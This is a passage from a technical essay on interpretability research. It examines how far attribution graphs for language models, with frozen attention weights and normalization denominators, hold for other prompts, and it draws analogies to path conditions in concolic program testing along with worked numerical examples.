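These figures are for one head with given scores. In a model, each score is the dot product of a query and a key computed from the residual stream, which is why Ameisen and colleagues describe the QK circuit as a quadratic form over the residual stream. If a query and a key each change by a vector 5% as long as the original, their dot product can change by up to 10.25% of the product of the two lengths. If that product is 10 after the scaling inside the softmax, d could be slightly above 1 and the factor exp(2d) − 1 nearly 7. The head's output then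 alters the stream that the next layer's heads read, so their scores may change further. Worst-case bounds multiplied through many layers soon become useless, even where the actual changes partly cancel. How quickly real predictions deteriorate has to be measured, and Ameisen and colleagues did this by making changes inside the model.

### Asking a verifier instead

A program called a neural network verifier can sometimes find much tighter bounds than a derivation by hand, because it works with the actual weights. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use one to certify circuits, which are subgraphs of a network that researchers believe are responsible for some behavior. To isolate a circuit, researchers fix all activations outside it at constant values, which is also a form of concretization.

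Hadad and colleagues call a circuit input-robust if its output stays within a chosen tolerance of the full network's output for every input within a chosen distance of one or more reference inputs. To test this, they connect a copy of the circuit and the full network to the same input and use the verifier to check whether any input in that region makes the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance. If the verifier proves that none does, the agreement holds for infinitely many inputs without anyone having to run them.

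Under their second definition, a circuit is patching-robust if it agrees with the network on the reference inputs for every set of outside activations that some input in the region could produce. Applied to an attribution graph, the first definition would keep the frozen quantities at their recorded values and change the prompt, while the second would keep the prompt and let the frozen quantities take any values that nearby prompts produce.

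They ran the experiments on vision models, using a verifier called α-β-CROWN. According to the paper, circuits that earlier methods selected by testing a sample of inputs stopped agreeing with the network under even infinitesimal changes to the input. The certified circuits are guaranteed to agree with it throughout the region. This work is the nearest published counterpart to bounding the frozen values of a graph, but it differs from a path condition for a language model in two ways.

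A verifier can determine exactly whether an attribution graph is accurate throughout a region when every function involved is piecewise linear, as in a ReLU network. The frozen side of the graph would qualify, but the original transformer contains softmax and division. The verifier would have to use approximate bounds for these, so it might fail to certify a region where the graph is accurate.

The certificate is also limited to outputs, whereas a path condition fixes the steps in between as well. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network that shows the difference, although they use it to discuss how small a circuit can be. The network has six nodes and two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its output always equals the second input. One node alone computes this output. So do two other nodes together, one copying the first input and the other computing the exclusive-or of both inputs. Both circuits agree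 with the network on every possible input, so even a perfect guarantee about outputs doesn't determine which of them, if either, describes how the network works.

### Which prompts are nearby?

Hadad and colleagues define a region as a ball of vectors, and an image classifier accepts any point in it as an image. Most points in a ball around a prompt's vectors correspond to no text, a problem DeepCheck had with film reviews. A verifier that searches the whole ball can therefore reject a graph because of a vector that no prompt produces.

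We could count changed tokens instead. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a ten-token prompt has about 500,000 neighbors that differ in one token. We could run all of them on a small model to see where the equations hold, which would replace the proof with an exhaustive test. Over 100 billion neighbors differ in two tokens, too many to test exhaustively. Counting tokens also treats very different edits as equal. Replacing "now" with "not" may change the attention scores far more than swapping one city for another.

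The derivation for one head suggests a third definition, in which two prompts are near each other if no attention score moves by more than d, no denominator by more than some percentage and no error vector by more than some length. This definition uses exactly the quantities that the guarantee depends on. However, nobody can tell from the text alone whether two prompts are near. Checking requires running the model on the second prompt, and at that point one could compute a new graph instead. The check would still save the longer work of interpreting that graph, because if the second prompt passes, the labels and groupings from the first carry over within the stated error.

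Prompts of different lengths raise a separate difficulty. A head's attention pattern is a triangular table with 55 weights for ten tokens and 66 for eleven, and the extra eleven weights have no recorded values to compare with. Prompt length is a real branch condition, like the loop count y = 2 in King's power program, and by that standard a graph for a ten-token prompt doesn't apply to any eleven-token prompt.

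That is too strict for practical purposes, since adding one word to the name of an organisation shouldn't by itself make the explanation of its acronym worthless. We can compare the two prompts if we match up the old positions and treat the new token as one that previously had zero weight. If the other scores and values stay the same and the new token receives weight w, the head's output becomes:

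```
new output = (1 − w) · old output + w · (value at the new token)
```

In the worked head, a third position with score 0 and value 1 gets a weight of 0.11. The output falls from 4.52 to 4.15 and the feature stays on. If the new position has a score of 2 instead, it gets a weight of 0.47, the output falls to 2.87 and the feature switches off. So the feature stays on as long as the extra token's weight is small. In practice, inserting a token would also change the other scores a little, because it shifts the positions of all later tokens and may change their vectors.

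Matching positions between two prompts requires judgment. It's straightforward when one prompt is the other plus a word, but much harder for a paraphrase or for a name that the tokenizer splits differently, as with "Ralph" at the start of a text.

### Do smooth quantities have paths at all?

One could object that a transformer has nothing for a path condition to describe, because a path is a sequence of discrete outcomes, while attention weights and denominators vary continuously. On this view, the whole comparison is mistaken, and calling these quantities "concretized" only hides the difference.

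However, concolic execution needed recorded conditions for smooth quantities long before anyone applied it to transformers. When CUTE replaces x·y with 3·y, the program hasn't branched and multiplication is smooth, but the formula is valid only if x = 3. The condition is necessary because the tool replaced a variable with a number, which an attribution graph also does, thousands of times.

The objection is right about what happens when we replace equations with tolerances. Every input to a program follows exactly one path, so the path conditions divide the inputs into separate classes, but regions defined by a tolerance overlap. Suppose we fix the worked head's values at 5 and 1 and accept a formula if its error is at most 0.5. A run with a score difference of 2 gives the formula 4.52, which is acceptable for every difference above about 1.13. A run with a difference of 1 gives 3.92, which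 is acceptable between about 0.43 and 1.78. A prompt with a difference of 1.5, whose true output is 4.27, belongs to both regions, so two graphs with different numbers are equally acceptable explanations of it. Attribution graphs also have no counterpart to a directed search that exercises every path once, because there is no list of regions to work through and each region's edge depends on the chosen tolerance.

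This matters mainly for heads that divide their attention between positions. A head with scores of 10 and 0 reads almost entirely from the first position. If its values are 5 and 1, lowering the first score by 2 changes its output by about 0.001, compared with 1.52 when the scores started at 2 and 0. The refined bound also gives about 0.001. Such a head behaves nearly like a branch that selects one position, and its frozen weights can be correct for many prompts.

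The objection is more serious for feature thresholds, which are branches in the transcoder but not in the original model. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1.5 has a pre-activation of 1.6 and writes to a single number in the stream, where the true MLP output is 2.0. The transcoder supplies 1.6 and the error term supplies 0.4. A slight change of wording then lowers the pre-activation to 1.4 and the true output to 1.9. The feature switches off, the transcoder supplies nothing, and the recomputed error term jumps to 1.9, although the true output changed by only 0.1.

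The local replacement model, with its error term frozen at 0.4 and the feature now off, gives 0.4 for this number. The graph's linear formula, continued past the threshold as though the feature were still on, gives 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.8, which is much closer to the true value. Crossing a feature threshold changes which features the explanation should mention but may have little effect on the model's behavior. A program's branches are in the code under test, but these thresholds come from the transcoder. A researcher who trained a second transcoder on the same model would get different thresholds and a different path condition for the same prompt.

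## Frozen attention and what a graph cannot say about it

Ameisen and colleagues defend freezing attention because it splits the problem of understanding a transformer into the questions of what the heads move between positions, given where they read from, and why they read from those positions. With the attention pattern fixed, the first question has an exact linear answer, and a researcher can study the second separately, through the QK circuit.

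The division is reasonable, and a concolic tool does something similar when it fixes a memory address and keeps the contents as a variable. But freezing the attention weights gives all the credit for a head's output to the values, so a word that matters only because it directs attention gets none. In the acronym graph, "National" has almost no influence on "DAG", and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly through the attention patterns.

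"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" uses case studies in which attention wasn't the crux of the computation. It also reports many prompts on which attention was the crux, and describes the resulting graphs as "essentially useless".

### When the frozen part holds the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes this prompt with "Sally":

```
I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt
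```

The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier name to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the output itself. It therefore explains the answer by the earlier occurrence of "Sally". But "visiting" and "sad" also occurred earlier, and the graph does not explain why the model copied "Sally" instead of another word.

Researchers already had a good account of this behavior in small models. An induction head attends to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Here the current word is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed the earlier "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method could count as a step backwards on this example, since older methods had found the mechanism.

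As a program, the computation is roughly this:

```
i = position just after the earlier "Aunt"     # i = 6
output = word[i]
```

A tool that concretizes the index i records `output = word[6]`. This formula still works if Sally becomes Ruth, because position 6 then holds "Ruth". It fails if the text mentions "Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob" and ends with "Uncle", because position 6 still holds "Sally" and the answer should be "Bob". The frozen graph has the same weakness because it omits how position 6 was chosen, which is the whole mechanism in this example.

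The other example is a multiple-choice question that asks what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the letter itself and to a feature active on the tokens following "(B)". The graph for a chemistry question whose answer was also B might look much the same, since no part of this graph depends on 1945 being correct.

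Working by hand, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to fire on the correct option of multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features are crucial. The researchers guessed that the model marks the right option, and that a later head attends to the mark and copies the letter stored with it, but they couldn't test this with a graph that doesn't show why the head attends there.

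### Writing a score as pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover those reasons. Before the softmax, a head's score for two positions is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either position's stream vector while the other stays fixed. If we write each vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

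```
score = x_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_k
      = sum over i, j of a_i · b_j · (f_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K f_j)
        + terms for bias and reconstruction error
```

Here a_i is the activation of feature i at the reading position (the query side), b_j is the activation of feature j at the position being read (the key side), and the f vectors are the features' directions. Kamath and colleagues call this a QK attribution. The terms add up exactly to the score, and the researcher lists them by size.

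One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two kinds of pair contribute strongly, and the combinations across them don't. With invented numbers, the main terms might be:

| Query side, on the last "Mary" | Key side, on "Sue" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary", active at 2 | "token after 'Mary'", active at 3 | 2 · 3 · 0.5 = 3 |
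| "name of aunt or uncle", active at 1 | "name of aunt or uncle", active at 2 | 1 · 2 · 1 = 2 |

The score is 5. If the text called Mary Sue a neighbor instead, the pair for aunts would drop out and the score would fall to 3. A frozen weight doesn't show how the score would change. But the expansion is long. With 100 active features on each side, it has 10,000 feature pairs for every head and every two positions.

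To connect these scores to a graph, one has to know which heads carried each edge. In the original graphs the number of routes through heads behind a single edge grows exponentially with the number of layers it spans. Kamath and colleagues therefore train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans a single layer. The share of an edge that one head carries, called its head loading, is then easy to compute:

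```
loading = a_s · a_t · (f_tᵀ W_O W_V f_s) · attention weight
```

A researcher picks an edge from source feature s to target feature t, sees which heads carried it, and opens the QK attributions for those heads.

The new graphs, however, have no transcoders, so attributions through the MLP layers are no longer linear, and Kamath and colleagues warn that they may be highly specific to the prompt. In concolic terms, the new graphs recover an expression for a value that the old graphs copied, but lose the exactness that transcoders gave the MLP steps.

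On the Aunt Sally prompt, the method found two steps. Early heads move information from the first "Aunt" to the name after it, because "first name" features on the query side match "title before a name" features on the key side. Later heads then attend from the second "Aunt" to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only inside the QK circuits of the relevant heads, the model stopped copying the name and predicted generic aunt names instead.

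They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough. They attribute this to the hydra effect, a form of self-repair in which other heads start reading from "Sally" when the usual ones stop. A graph with frozen attention can't show this backup, because its heads never change where they read.

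In the World War II question, the heads that fetch the answer respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. This response comes partly from a constant bias on the query side, so the heads always tend somewhat to read from correct answers, and do so more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. This supports the earlier guess. How the model determined that 1945 was correct remains mostly unknown, because error nodes hide the inputs from other words.

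Their clearest case against summing over heads is a question about whether a banana is yellow. The model answers "Yes", or "No" if the question says "red". In both graphs, the decisive features receive strong input from "banana", and the features that supply it don't explain why the answers differ. But different heads carry this input, one set when the color fits the fruit and another when it doesn't. The answer depends on which heads read from "banana", and a graph with frozen attention leaves this out.

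When Kamath and colleagues reduced a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

The paper lists several limits of its method. The method explains attention scores, but the attention pattern also depends on competition between positions. It shows negative contributions at every position, but researchers have to find the important ones by hand. It also leaves out word order, which must matter if a text mentions several aunts.

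### Finding the signals behind one decision

ACC++, the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), starts from an attention head's weights instead of a trained dictionary of features. It needs one run of the original model and no replacement model.

It relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts. For a head's QK matrix, each part consists of a query-side direction u, a key-side direction v and a strength σ:

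```
score = sum over k of (x_q · u_k) · σ_k · (v_k · x_k')
```

Here x_q and x_k' are the stream vectors at the two positions. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such parts. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that on a given prompt 20 or fewer of them, and often only two or three, account for most of an attention score. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, divide the same space differently and find parts that match semantic categories.

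ACC++ splits the token embedding and the output of every earlier head and MLP layer along these directions, and treats each piece as a separate candidate signal. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, 144 components times 64 directions gives about 9,200 candidates on each side.

For every candidate, ACC++ records how much it adds to the score of every position the head could have read from. Suppose there are ten positions, and only three candidates matter:

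| Candidate | Added to the chosen position | Added to each of the other nine | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.39 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The chosen position's score is 3 above the others, so its weight is 0.69. C adds the most to that score but nothing to the weight, because it raises every competitor's score by the same amount. Integrated gradients assigns credit by scaling all the scores up together from zero and adding up each candidate's effect on the weight along the way. The credits sum to 0.59, the difference between 0.69 and the 0.10 that the position would get if the head weighted all positions equally.

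ACC++ then removes the candidates in order of credit until the weight drops below a threshold. The threshold is a constant between 1.5 and 2.5, divided by the number of positions, so here it is between 0.15 and 0.25. Removing A leaves a weight of 0.23. If the threshold is 0.25, ACC++ stops there and A is the whole explanation. If it is 0.15, ACC++ has to remove B too. The constant comes from a bend in the distribution of attention weights, and Franco and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic.

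ACC++ runs the procedure for the query side and again for the key side, where it removes a candidate from all positions at once to account for competition between positions. It then repeats the procedure for the heads that wrote the selected signals, and so on back through the model. ACC++ also handles models that encode word order by rotating queries and keys, because it applies the rotation to the residual stream vectors before the analysis.

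The search doesn't stop until the attention weight has dropped, so the selected signals cause that weight by construction. Franco and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence by testing the method on tasks that interpretability researchers have already studied closely, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". The heads it found overlapped with published circuits about as well as those from its predecessor, ACC, but the graphs were much smaller. On the Mary and John task in Gemma-2 2B, the average graph shrank from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges to 87 nodes and 215 edges.

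Removing the selected signals also changed how well the models did the task much more than removing random signals did. This is better evidence than graph size because it concerns the models' answers.

To label the signals, a language model described each one from the texts on which it was strongest, and a language-model judge then tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The decline is a concern for using the method on large models, although three models are too few to establish a trend. ACC++ also can't trace back through an MLP layer, so the explanation ends at any signal that an MLP layer wrote.

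### From a reason to a condition

Both methods explain an attention weight that the graph only copies. Whether the explanation also gives a condition one could check on another prompt depends on the softmax.

Softmax is a known function, so we can write the condition down. A head gives position s a weight of at least t exactly when:

```
sum over the other positions k of exp(score_k − score_s)  ≤  (1 − t) / t
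```

With ten positions and t = 0.9, it is enough for every other score to be at least 4.4 below that of s. Replacing each score with its full expansion into pairs turns this into a condition on features, much like the comparisons that a handwritten function model preserves for a concolic tool. The expansions also show how far each score moves between two prompts, which the bound on a frozen head's error requires.

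But the condition depends on the scores of all ten positions, whereas a researcher usually explains only one. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out that a head can follow the rule "read from A if it is present, otherwise from B" by scoring A higher. Suppose B scores 5 and eight other positions score 0. B gets a weight of 0.95, and the QK attribution for B explains its score of 5. If we add a word that scores 10, B's score doesn't change, but its weight falls below 0.01. The original result therefore depended on that word being absent, and no term in B's attribution represents its absence.

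Luger and colleagues say they would not have detected logic of this kind, because they have so far studied one pair of positions at a time.

Even for one pair, a short list of the largest terms can mislead. *HeadVis* describes a head that helps with years, which the tokenizer splits in two (1776 becomes "1" and "776"). The head attends from "776" to "1". The QK attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits, which suggests that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the team ran all of these years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They conclude that attributions on single examples "don't give a rule that predicts the circuit on arbitrary inputs".

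In a text about Zambia, another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had stored features for Zambia. The strongest pair in the attribution joined an Ivory Coast feature to a Zambia feature. The team suspected that the head connects things that don't belong together, so they replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia. The attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as expected. With the 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The team had guessed the direction of the effect correctly, but nobody could have predicted 0.27 from the attribution.

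Conditions taken from one prompt can also be too narrow. Luger and colleagues re-examined the head that selects answers in the World War II question and found no multiple-choice questions among the texts that activated it most. The head also works on sentiment labels and on dialogue between two speakers, using entirely different features each time. The presence of a correct-answer feature is therefore only part of the condition for this head to attend to a position.

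An ACC++ explanation is instead a claim that, on this prompt, the weight would have dropped below the threshold without certain signals. It accounts for the softmax correctly, but only for removals from the same run. The signals may not be enough elsewhere. In the example with ten positions, A alone would give a weight of 0.45, not 0.69, and a stronger competitor could reduce it to almost zero. The signals aren't always necessary elsewhere either, since Franco and colleagues find that the same head can respond to quite different signals on differently worded prompts.

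The condition is correct if we keep every term for every position, but checking it requires running the model on the second prompt, which gives the new attention weights directly. So the expansion is mainly useful for explaining why the two sets of weights differ.

To check a condition without running the model, we need it stated in terms of text. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derive such rules for GPT-2 small. They criticize circuit methods for treating attention as a constant, and look for rules such as "this feature fires on 'then' if 'If' came earlier". In the first layer, where features correspond to tokens, we can check a rule by reading the text.

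Friedman and colleagues score rules by precision, the share of texts satisfying the rule on which the feature fires, and recall, the share of texts on which the feature fires that satisfy the rule. A sound path condition would have 100% precision, and a complete one would have 100% recall. They report that about 100 rules describe a majority of features well, with worse results in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared the texts on which a feature fired most strongly with random texts on which it didn't fire at all.

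Positions compete for attention here too. One feature fires at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://", but the word "twitter" earlier in the text draws the head's attention away and suppresses the feature. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that match a rule also contain such a distractor, so a sound rule has to list the words that must be absent. The rules predict whether a feature fires but not how strongly, so they could replace a graph's branch conditions but not its copied weights.

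## Predicting the effect of changes to the same prompt

DART checks its predictions by running the program on the solver's new input and comparing the branches the program takes with the predicted ones. The nearest counterpart for an attribution graph is a perturbation experiment. A researcher changes some features partway through a run on the same prompt, lets the rest of the model compute, and compares the result with what the graph's edges imply.

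DART changes the program's input, so a user could have caused the new run. A perturbation keeps the prompt but overwrites part of the model's internal state, as a programmer can change a variable's value in a debugger. There may be no prompt that produces the resulting state. The graph's path condition also requires every normalization denominator to equal its recorded value, and almost any change to the residual stream changes a denominator. The graph's equations are therefore not guaranteed to hold after a perturbation, and the experiment measures their error.

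### Suppressing and amplifying features

Ameisen and colleagues suppress a feature by replacing its activation with zero or a negative number, and amplify it by increasing its activation. They then adjust the MLP outputs by the resulting change in the transcoder's reconstruction. In the library described in *circuit-tracer*, the user gives a layer, a token position, a feature and its new value.

Cross-layer features make this harder because they write to several layers. Suppose layer 1 writes 4 into the stream and layer 2 responds by writing 2. A single cross-layer feature might account for both. If we subtract its contributions of 4 and 2 while the model runs, layer 1's output becomes 0, so layer 2 also writes 0 before we subtract anything from it. Subtracting 2 then leaves −2, so we have removed layer 2's response twice.

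Constrained patching avoids this by working out the changed MLP outputs in advance. The researcher picks a range of layers, subtracts the feature's contribution from each layer's recorded output, and holds the outputs at the new values. In the example, they become 4 − 4 = 0 and 2 − 2 = 0. The model then computes the later layers with these outputs in place. The drawback is that the MLP outputs inside the range can't respond to the change. If a feature in layer 1 excites one in layer 3 and the range is layers 1 to 5, the layer 3 feature changes, but this doesn't affect the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5.

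The choice of the range of layers affects the result. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond that promote parts of "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off as the range approached layer 13 and then to shrink, because a longer range starts to cover the features that pass the effect on. For each group of features, they reported the range with the largest effect on the output.

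Iterative patching recomputes every feature that reads from a changed layer and adjusts the MLP outputs again. This captures knock-on effects within the range, but only as the transcoder represents them, and errors build up with repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking individual edges, while the *circuit-tracer* library uses iterative patching by default.

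One such experiment set Claude 3.5 Haiku's "ends in 6" features to the negative of their original values while the model computed 36+59. This suppressed the features for "6 plus 9" and for sums ending in 5, but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as the separate paths in the graph imply, and the ones digit became that of 9+9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph could therefore be used to predict which digit would change, but not its new value.

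### How closely the effects matched

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph by setting its activation to zero, and measured how much each downstream feature changed relative to its original activation. They applied each ablation by constrained patching over three layers, starting at the layer the feature reads from. They then compared the changes with the graph's influence scores, which add up the strengths of all paths from one feature to another.

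The average Spearman correlation was 0.72. This statistic compares two rankings, and is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. So the graphs were fairly good at identifying which ablations would matter most to which features. The score doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes were right. It also doesn't measure whether the graphs distinguished increases from decreases, because the influence scores are unsigned and the team took the absolute value of each change.

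A second test compared the local replacement model with the underlying model as a whole. The team made the same change to both, subtracted each model's unperturbed state, and compared the differences layer by layer. They perturbed upstream features, random directions, and the directions that features read from.

They compared the changes in two ways. Cosine similarity measures whether two changes point the same way, whatever their lengths. Normalized squared error also depends on their lengths. If the underlying model's state changes by (3, 4) and the replacement's by (6, 8), the cosine similarity is 1. The squared error is 25, and dividing it by the squared length of the true change, also 25, gives a normalized error of 1, the same as predicting no change.

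One layer after the perturbation, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized error about 0.4. If the team normalized the error as in this example, a cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever the relative sizes of the two vectors. Most of the error at that depth would therefore come from the difference in direction.

Over later layers, predictions of direction gradually became less accurate, while errors in size became what Ameisen and colleagues call "catastrophically" worse, especially with larger transcoders. They conclude that their predictions are reasonably good a few layers downstream but much worse after many layers. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results for direction.

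### What frozen attention keeps out of the test

Ameisen and colleagues fixed attention patterns at their original values in their perturbation experiments, including in the underlying model when they compared it with the replacement model. Their results therefore measure how well the graph predicts the behavior of a model whose attention patterns can't change.

In King's power program, a run with X = 5 and Y = 2 gives the formula x·x. Suppose we pause the run, change Y to 3, and force the loop to run exactly twice. The program returns 25, as the formula predicts. If we let the loop test its condition, it would run three times and return 125, so forcing the loop hides the formula's failure when Y changes.

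With attention frozen, some effects inside the experiment are uninformative. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the score of a word. The edge from A to B is the product of A's decoder vectors, the frozen attention and B's encoder vector. When we suppress A, constrained patching removes those same decoder vectors, and the same attention carries the change to B. Ameisen and colleagues write that the experiment is "nearly forced" to confirm such direct edges, and is guaranteed to when the patching range ends at the layer where the target feature reads. The effects on C and on the word's score are informative because they depend on how the real MLP layers respond to the change in B.

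The correlation of 0.72 covers all downstream features, including nearby ones whose response is mostly direct. The correlation for knock-on effects alone could be lower.

The tests on groups of features are also lenient. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, checked only whether the others moved in the expected direction, and picked the range that had the largest effect. They describe this validation as "very coarse" and note that predictions from the graphs are much finer than it can test. Perturbation experiments don't test whether the graph describes a different prompt, since every run starts from the same text.

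### Why the sizes go wrong

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size arise because the local replacement model doesn't recompute the normalization denominators. Feature T from the earlier worked example, which receives input from P, Q and an error node, shows how this could happen. T's formula divides by 10, the size of the stream in the original run. If we multiply P's activation by some factor and leave everything else alone, the size changes:

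| P multiplied by | Residual stream | T with the frozen denominator | T with the true denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (8, 20) | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 (original run) | (2, 14) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0 | (−4, 8) | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| −1 | (−10, 2) | −0.6 | −0.8 |

The frozen formula predicts the right direction in every row, but it predicts that doubling P will raise T by 1.8. The true increase is about 0.15 because P also lengthens the stream, which shrinks every contribution to T, including P's own.

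The 10 in T's formula is a concretized value, like the 567 in Godefroid's hash example, and it also goes out of date when the input changes. But the hash affected a branch, so one run exposed the mistake. An outdated denominator only makes a number somewhat too large or too small, and the error carries through later layers. If each of ten layers overstated a change by 20%, the final estimate of the change would be about six times too large.

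The frozen denominators alone don't explain why larger transcoders had larger errors, because the same denominators are frozen for transcoders of every size. The transcoder may also respond wrongly to a change, because it is trained to match the MLP layer's output on ordinary text, not how that output changes with the input. An August 2025 note by Chris Olah on the Transformer Circuits Thread explores the idea that "Jacobian matching", which trains the transcoder to reproduce the layer's derivatives as well as its outputs, might help. This would still leave the denominators and attention weights frozen.

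### Why interventions need large factors

In many of their experiments, Ameisen and colleagues had to change features by more than the graph implies. Setting a feature to zero often wasn't enough to change the model's answer, so they used negative multiples of its original activation. When they added a feature that had been off, they often made it much stronger than it normally gets. In the acronym example, the "say _A" group contains one feature, while the "say D_" group has six. Reversing the "say _A" group had only a minor effect on the answer, but setting it to −5 times its original value had a visible effect.

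They suspect that the interventions only partly capture the model's mechanisms, even when the features do what the graph shows. Many features play similar roles, so changing a few leaves others doing the same job. Constrained patching also makes it hard to measure a feature's entire effect, because the researcher has to end the range of patched layers somewhere. Features that were off before the intervention may also turn on and weaken its effect.

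The frozen denominator could also contribute. T has a threshold of 1.5, and according to the graph, cutting P to 17% of its original activation should switch T off. With the true denominator, T switches off only when P is at about −16% of its original activation, because in this case weakening P also shrinks the stream, which strengthens what T reads from Q.

Multiplying a feature's activation by a large factor makes an experiment less useful as a check on the graph. The edge from "say _A" measures the feature's contribution at its actual activation. An effect at −5 shows that the feature can influence the answer, but such a large change also moves the residual stream, the true attention weights and the normalization denominators further from their original values.

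### Measurements with attention free to change

*DifFRACT* makes the closest later measurement, on the image generator FLUX.1. It tests 86 graphs by ablating features in the original model while the rest of the computation runs normally, so the attention weights and denominators can change. In each graph, it ablates the 30 features with the most influence on other features, one at a time, and measures the change in each of the other 29. It then compares these 870 changes with the influence scores.

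| Graphs | Number | Mean Spearman correlation | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining an image feature | 51 | 0.68 | 0.35 and 0.90 |
| Explaining a text feature | 35 | 0.55 | 0.32 and 0.73 |

The paper calls the result for image features comparable to the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues found. This suggests that the graphs can rank effects fairly well even when attention responds to the change. However, pairs with similar predicted influence could still have true effects that differed by a factor of ten or more. The paper notes that the 86 graphs come from its own case studies and so aren't an independent sample.

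The gap between 0.72 and 0.68 doesn't measure how much freezing attention worsens the predictions. *DifFRACT* uses a different kind of model, per-layer transcoders, and only the most influential features. It also compares influence, which is a share of the target's input, with the absolute change in the target, whereas Ameisen and colleagues divided each change by the target's original activation. Any of these differences could change the correlation by a few hundredths.

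Other papers report faithfulness figures that measure different things. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* uses the 98.7% agreement between its smallest replacement model and the original to rule out poor transcoders as the reason a circuit was missing. Agreement on outputs is not enough to rule them out, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also argues about transcoders. Perturbations are more informative, because mechanisms that produce the same output on an unperturbed run may respond differently when perturbed.

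However, the disturbance has to reach the original model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) removes the source layer with the highest attribution score, and accuracy on a 100-class image task falls from 80.54% to 74.94%. But it removes the layer from the transcoder's reconstruction of the final layer, so the removal does not affect the original model's attention and MLP layers.

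Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, tested ten language models without transcoders. They kept about 1% of the operations in each model and recovered 40% to 60% of the probability in its next-token prediction. A small part of the computation can therefore reproduce much of a prediction, but this result does not show how one feature responds to a change in another.

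*Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits a fact stored in a model's weights and then makes new graphs with the original transcoder. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and the median completeness score by about 0.06, while the scores on neighboring prompts hardly changed. These scores don't show whether the original graph could have predicted the edit's effect.

None of these measurements isolates the effect of freezing attention. The Aunt Sally experiment by Kamath and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. In it, attention heads that weren't frozen partly compensated for the intervention, but the experiment doesn't measure how much freezing attention reduces the accuracy of a graph's predictions.

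A controlled test would run each ablation on the same prompts under all four combinations of frozen or free attention patterns and frozen or free denominators. The earlier attention head, with scores of 2 and 0 and values of 5 and 1, illustrates the kind of difference this test could find. Suppose an ablation lowers the first value to 4 and the first score to 1.5. With frozen attention, the head's output falls by 0.88, from 4.52 to 3.64. With free attention it falls by 1.07, so freezing attention leaves out about a sixth of the effect. In a full model, the missing part could be larger or smaller, or could have the opposite sign. The test needs no new transcoder, only three more runs of the model for each ablation.

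## Carrying an explanation from one prompt to others

A second prompt follows the path of an attribution graph only if it turns the same features on and off and reproduces the attention weights, normalization denominators and error terms that the graph copied. If this is the right counterpart of a path condition, we should expect three things:

- A graph applies exactly only to prompts that meet the condition, and very few do.
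- Researchers can't describe a whole model by collecting graphs one prompt at a time.
- Shared parts carry over between prompts, such as individual features and the weights between them, but whole graphs don't.

The claim about exactness follows from how a graph is constructed, so it needs no experiment. Experiments can measure how much the graphs for similar prompts differ and test whether their shared parts have the same function for each prompt.

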